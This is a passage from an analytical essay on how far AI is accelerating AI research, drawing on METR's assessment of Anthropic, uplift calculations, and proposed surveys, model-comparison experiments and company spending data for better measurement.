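METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. However, METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

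### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check that 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

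The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

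### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra reads the project's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project.

It isn't clear that Anthropic has met the twofold threshold. Two points suggest it has: METR's best estimate of the acceleration is about 2, and Anthropic's policy requires only that the acceleration be plausibly linked to automation. But the policy has two baselines, and METR's estimate doesn't clearly meet the threshold against either. One baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI helped much. METR's comparison period may include a relatively slow stretch for the company, and the estimate would be lower against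 a faster period.

The other baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase of 0.9. Without AI, progress would still be 1.18 times as fast, so AI makes today's pace 1.6 times what it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before for AI to double the pace by this measure. That is within the range of METR's estimates but well above its central one.

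### From the observed pace back to uplift

The labour-and-compute rule can also be run backwards to infer uplift from METR's estimate. If research speedup equals uplift to the power of 0.55, then uplift equals speedup to the power of 1/0.55 (about 1.82). If AI caused all of a 1.9x speedup, it would be making researchers about 3.2 times as productive (1.9^1.82), which is not far from the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in March.

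The table does the same for other estimates of the pace. Its last column adds Greenblatt's assumption that a third of progress comes from more training compute.

| Pace relative to before | Where the figure comes from | Implied uplift | Implied uplift if a third of progress comes from training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.4 | All developers included | 1.8x | 2.4x |
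| 1.6 | 1.9, with 80% of the increase due to AI | 2.4x | 3.3x |
| 1.9 | Main analysis, all of it due to AI | 3.2x | 4.7x |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 6.9x | 12x |

The table can't show which figure is right. It is compatible with the 4x, but also with the 2x that METR's respondents reported, Greenblatt's 1.55x and even, at the extreme, the 12x from the Slack polls.

The rule for converting between uplift and research pace adds more uncertainty. For a pace of 1.9, the implied uplift is 2.5x if the exponent is 0.7 and 8.5x if it is 0.3. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, with an elasticity of 0.5, the implied uplift is 7.2x. Small errors in uplift shrink when converted to research pace, so errors in pace grow when converted back to uplift.

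METR also measured something different from what the rule describes, namely how fast benchmark scores rose, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic could raise those scores faster by training more on similar tasks, even if its researchers made discoveries at the old rate. Conversely, research could speed up in ways that benchmarks miss, such as better judgement about open-ended problems.

The figures also cover different periods. Staff gave the 4x estimate in March 2026 for one model, whereas the 1.9 figure describes a whole year, and METR thinks much of the acceleration early in that year had other causes. Researchers already used AI during METR's comparison period, so the calculation gives the increase in uplift since then, not the total uplift. If AI already made researchers 1.2 times as productive in that period, an increase of 3.2x would put them at about 3.9x.

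Hiring could cause an error in the other direction. If the researcher who credited hiring was right, part of the faster pace came from Anthropic having more people, and the calculation wrongly counts their work as higher productivity per person.

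## Measurements that would calibrate the models better

The pace of progress at Anthropic is compatible with almost any uplift because forecasters have to guess how the two are linked. Better surveys, experiments that compare AI models, and figures that only AI companies have could replace some of those guesses.

### Changes to the surveys

METR advises AI companies that survey their staff to ask about value instead of speed, and to define value carefully. Changing the wording takes almost no effort and would make Cadillac tasks less likely to inflate the answers.

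METR also suggests asking managers, or people who study productivity, how much more value employees produce with AI. Managers decide how much to spend on AI tools and can compare one team or quarter with another. But they may not be more accurate than employees. In METR's 2025 trial, outside experts expected larger time savings than the developers did, though the experts hadn't seen the work. Managers who have approved a large AI budget also have a motive to believe it was well spent. A company could ask managers and employees about the same teams and compare their answers with an objective measure of output.

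Surveying the same people again, as METR hopes to do, would separate growth in uplift from changes in who answered, which the Anthropic and Atlassian surveys can't do. The main risk is that people who have lost interest in AI won't answer again, which would make uplift seem to grow faster than it did.

Respondents would also think harder about what AI is worth to them if METR actually took away some people's tools for a month, as it has suggested. One standard method is to ask a person for the lowest payment they would accept for a month without AI, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least that high, the person takes the money and loses the tools. People gain nothing by naming a false price, because it determines only whether the exchange happens, not how much they receive.

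METR suggests asking employers, as well as workers, how much they would have to be paid to give up AI, because employers capture most of the gain from it. It also suggests asking workers the same question about other tools. If engineers wanted nearly as much to give up their usual code editor as to give up AI, their answers about AI would be poor evidence of a large uplift.

To use the month without AI as an experiment on output as well, researchers would have to remove access from some people regardless of their price, and pay them enough to agree. Otherwise, people with a high price would nearly always keep their tools. They are probably the ones AI helps most, so the experiment would repeat the selection problem of the earlier trial.

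### Records to set beside a survey

Chan and colleagues propose staff surveys as one of several metrics, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. They recommend that companies use surveys partly to find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which a single company-wide average can't show. Their other metrics include randomised trials, how researchers divide their time, the number of researchers, how a company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital.

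Time records would help calibrate Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output, which assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In that model, they would now spend 17% of their time coding if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work were 0.5, and 83% if it were 2. Time-tracking software, which Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations develop, could easily distinguish between these shares. It can't recover how researchers spent their time before AI, so companies would need old calendars or project records to check the assumption that they spent half of it coding.

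If research speeds up, forecasters could use headcount data to subtract the effect of hiring. Headcount is also one of the easier metrics to collect, and Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate it from public sources.

### An experiment with two AI models

After developers refused to work without AI in its second trial, METR considered running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All of them worked on the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data.)

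Participants had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

Both groups had a capable model, so participants had much less reason to refuse. They also couldn't hold back the tasks where AI would help most, because there was only one task. People may eventually refuse to use old models too, but researchers can then compare two recent ones.

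This comparison is closer to what the model of self-sustaining acceleration needs. A trial of AI against no AI measures everything AI has added so far, while the model's condition for such acceleration depends on how much the next gain in capability will add. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability among the data they most want for this part of the model.

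As an exercise, a forecaster can convert the pilot's result into a gain per ECI point by dividing ln(1.8), or 0.59, by the gap between the two models' scores. The gain exceeds the 15% threshold if the gap is under about 3.8 points, which is a little over three months of progress at the recent pace. Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, so Fable 5 would have to score below about 158.8 for the gain to exceed the threshold.

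But this treats a speedup on one task as a speedup in all research. The table shows how small the gap would have to be under other assumptions. It uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 where compute is fixed.

| What becomes 1.8x as fast | Increase in research effort | Gap below which the gain exceeds 15% per point |
|---|---|---|
| All research | 1.80x | 3.8 points |
| All of researchers' work, with compute fixed | 1.38x | 2.1 points |
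| Half of researchers' work, ignoring compute | 1.29x | 1.6 points |
| Half of researchers' work, with compute fixed | 1.15x | 0.9 points |

Opus 4.8 already scores 2.7 points higher than Opus 4.6. If Fable 5 scores at least as high as Opus 4.8, the pilot's result could exceed the threshold only under the assumption in the first row.

### Why one task and human hours are not enough

AI is unusually well suited to making a script run faster, because an agent can test each change and see at once whether it helped. Much research has slower feedback. METR (2026) held a tabletop exercise in which its researchers imagined working with far more capable AI. The write-up suggests that experiments, data collection from people, and comments from colleagues and advisers could take up the vast majority of a project's time. An agent might finish its part in minutes, but peer review and training runs take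 days or weeks, and an eight-hour task leaves out most of that waiting.

The 1.8x also depends on when the researchers compare the two groups. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's runtime by 50% in four hours and by 52% in eight. If people with the newer model reach 52% in 4.4 hours and then get stuck too, they count as 1.8x as fast, but both groups finish the day with scripts that run at nearly the same speed. Each group's full progress curve would show whether this had happened.

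Counting only active human time leaves out what the AI costs. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour. If a task takes eight hours and $50 of AI use with an older model, it costs $850. If it takes 4.4 hours and $400 of AI use with a newer model, it costs $840. The experiment would show a 1.8x speedup, but a company with a fixed budget would get little more research done because the newer model saves only $10 per task. In a July study of how well agents optimise the training of a small language model, METR (2026) measured ability by expenditure instead. It points out that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or only a human score after eight or 40 hours, so they can't show how people and AI compare at other budgets.

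A post on the LessWrong forum, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a broader test. Engineers would use each new model on about 50 tasks, such as building a basic JavaScript interpreter, and the organisers would estimate how long each task would take without AI. If the tasks took an average of one hour each with AI, the test would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research.

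The estimates of time without AI are the weak point, since someone has to guess that the interpreter would take 80 hours. But comparing two models doesn't require these estimates. If the interpreter takes two hours with one model and one hour with the next, the second is twice as fast whether the work would have taken 80 hours or 40 without AI. So the proposal is better suited to measuring the gain from extra capability than to measuring total uplift, which is its stated purpose.

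Fifty tasks would also reduce the effect of differences between engineers. If the ratio between two people's times on the same task typically varies by a factor of two, a measured speedup of 1.8x over 50 tasks would have a 95% interval of about 1.5x to 2.2x. With one pair of engineers on one task, the interval would be about 0.5x to 7x.

Researchers should also test more than two models, because two can show only the average gain between them. With three or more, they could check whether each ECI point now adds more than the last, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect. If participants also estimated their own speedup, these experiments would give new measurements of the error in self-reports with current tools.

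### Figures that only companies have

Experiments on single tasks can't show how much a laboratory's research depends on compute. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies how they divide their research spending between staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI that does research. If a company spends its money sensibly, each share equals the elasticity of research effort to that input, because otherwise the company could get more research for the same money by shifting some of it between inputs. The shares show which inputs the company believes help most, even if it is wrong.

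Spending shares would be a better basis for the labour exponent than Greenblatt's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. With an exponent of one third instead of 0.55, Anthropic's reported 4x would make research 1.59 times as fast instead of 2.14 times. But training costs aren't the same as a research budget, and companies now spend far more on running agents.

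The share of spending that goes to running AI for research is especially important, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no data on it. Suppose the compute used to run AI for research grows 100-fold in a year while all other research inputs triple. If that compute averages 2% of spending, total research effort grows 3.2-fold and the threshold rises from 15% per ECI point to 16%. If it averages 20%, research effort grows sixfold and the threshold rises to 25%.

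The same share determines how much a better model adds. Their estimates of the trade-off between better models and more copies imply that one ECI point would add 0.3% to 0.6% to research effort in the first case and 3% to 6% in the second. Both cases assume that algorithms still improve threefold a year, but that progress might have sped up if research effort had grown sixfold. To check, forecasters would need to know how much compute companies have used to train their recent models.

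A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute to find out how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. This would be expensive, though less so with AI in place of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The table shows what perfectly accurate managers would answer under two of the possibilities discussed earlier, assuming Greenblatt's weights and no loss from coordinating more people.

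| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46x | 1.37x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 1.38x | 1.29x | 2x |

If the elasticity is one, multiplying the first two answers gives the third. If it is 0.5, the product is only 1.78x. This test works in principle, but managers would have to tell 1.46x from 1.38x, and METR's respondents couldn't answer two versions of the same question consistently. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the two cases much better, with answers of 3.5x and 2.0x, but few managers have experienced such a change.

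Companies may not want to publish any of this, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. But calibration needs only shares and growth rates, which reveal less than the underlying amounts. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments confidentially collect figures such as how companies divide their compute, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. These totals would hide differences between companies but could still show whether the industry uses closer to 2% or 20% of its research compute to run AI researchers.
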